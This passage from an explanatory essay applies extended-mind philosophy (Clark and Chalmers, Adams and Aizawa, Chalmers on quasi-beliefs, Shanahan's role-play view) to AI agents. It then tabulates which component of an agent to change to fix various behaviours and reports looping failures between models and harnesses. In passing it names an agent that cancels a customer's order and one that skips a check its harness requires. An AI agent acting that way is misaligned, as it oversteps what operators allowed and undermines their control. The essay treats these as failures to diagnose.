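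In the best-known reply, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that depending on an object, however closely, doesn't make it part of one's mind. They also hold that real thoughts have meaning in their own right, unlike ink on a page, which has meaning only because people give it one. This second point may be less useful against an agent than against Otto, because someone who accepts it could say that everything in the model also has meaning only because people give it one.

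Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, as Clark and Chalmers argue, the notebook is still where his belief about the museum's address has to be corrected. If the museum moves, someone can cross out the old address without changing anything in his brain.

### What a customer is talking to

Chalmers returned to the subject in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He considers several things that the "you" in a chat might refer to:

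- **The model.** The same weights may be telling one customer that they love the blue sofa and another that they hate it, so it's hard to give the model either opinion.
- **The hardware.** A provider may send one chat to several machines in turn, and each machine may be handling many chats.
- **A virtual instance,** meaning the model as it runs on this one conversation, on whatever machines.
- **A thread,** meaning a series of such instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

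Chalmers favours the last two kinds of answer. He says these things have "quasi-beliefs", which something has if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as believing something. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or have beliefs in the full sense.

By the same standard, a memory store can join two chats into one longer thread. If a customer tells a shop's agent on Monday that she is moving house, and on Thursday the agent asks how the move went, it makes sense to treat her as talking to one thing on both days. If the shop deletes the agent's notes about her on Wednesday, Thursday's chat starts a new thread, even though the model's weights are the same.

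The standard also covers parts of the agent that a virtual instance doesn't include. Under the shop's coded rule, the agent pays every claim under $50. A customer can make sense of this behaviour by supposing that the agent "wants" to settle small claims quickly, even when the model's output favours refusal. That quasi-desire belongs to the model and the rule together. People outside observe the behaviour of the whole system, so a test based on interpreting behaviour will tend to attribute quasi-desires to that system.

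*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) presents a rival view, in which the model plays a character. On this view, the customer is talking to something like a character in a play, and "I decided to cancel your order" is one of its lines. That is a good reason not to treat the sentence as a report of what happened inside the model. But the order is cancelled whether or not the model was playing a character, and the manager has the same repair to make.

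### Which part would have to change?

Say we grant all of this, and the whole agent is what learns and decides. We can still ask which part would have to change for the behaviour to change, and who is able to change it:

| Behaviour | What to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a database that the shop has retired | The saved note, and any skill or summary made from it | Anyone with access to the store |
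| It pays every $20 claim | The coded rule | The shop's programmer |
| It sends calls to tools that don't exist | The tool names, or the weights | The operator for the names, the developer for the weights |
| It skips a check that the harness document requires | The wording, the model, or a coded check in place of the sentence | The operator |
| Its hidden reasoning contains a false belief | The stored reasoning | The provider, though the operator may be able to discard all of it |

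This answer doesn't depend on any theory of mind, so people can use the same table whether or not they accept the systems reply. It also works for models trained inside a harness, because where a habit came from is a separate question from where it is now. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the habit of writing `Go` came from the minimal harness, but by the time of the test it was in the weights. Restoring the old tool names would work around the habit in an afternoon, and further training might remove it.

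One limit of this answer is that swapping a part tests both what the old part did and how well the new one fits. Someone who put Qwen3.5-4B into Codex, saw a score of 3.8% and blamed the model would misjudge its ability to repair code. The more closely developers tune a model and a harness to each other, the more misleading a swap becomes. Testing each part in several combinations helps, since a model that fails in only one of four harnesses probably has a problem with that harness.

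A harder case arises when neither part shows the behaviour alone. Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness had produced a harness for command-line tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* ran it with gpt-5.4-mini, and many runs went in circles:

1. The model calls the tool that declares the task complete.
2. The harness returns a checklist and waits for the model to call the tool again.
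3. The model replies "DONE" in plain text.
4. The harness cancels the request to finish and warns that the reply contained no tool call.
5. The model sends a harmless command to satisfy the warning, and later declares the task complete again.

Of the 89 runs, 66 hit the time limit, and in 21 of those the work was already correct. One agent with a finished solution on disk kept going for 186 rounds, until it reached the one-hour limit.

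The model and the harness caused this loop together. It would have stopped if the harness had accepted "DONE" or if the model had called the tool twice. In a crossed comparison, which runs each model with each harness, the result would appear as an interaction between the two.

*JoMoHa* (2026) describes similar failures in a system whose training alternated between the model and its harness. On one household task, a later version of the model still had the behaviour it needed but failed when it ran with an older harness. In another case from the same run, the failure appeared when the model had no learned harness. The researchers could find this out only because they had kept the old versions of both parts and could recombine them. A company that updates both every week without saving old versions may never learn which change broke its agent.

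Only OpenAI can retrain gpt-5.4-mini, but anyone running the harness can edit its stopping rule. For an operator, changing the rule is therefore the practical way to address the loop. That doesn't mean the harness is at fault, because with a different model the same rule may be a sensible precaution against stopping too early.
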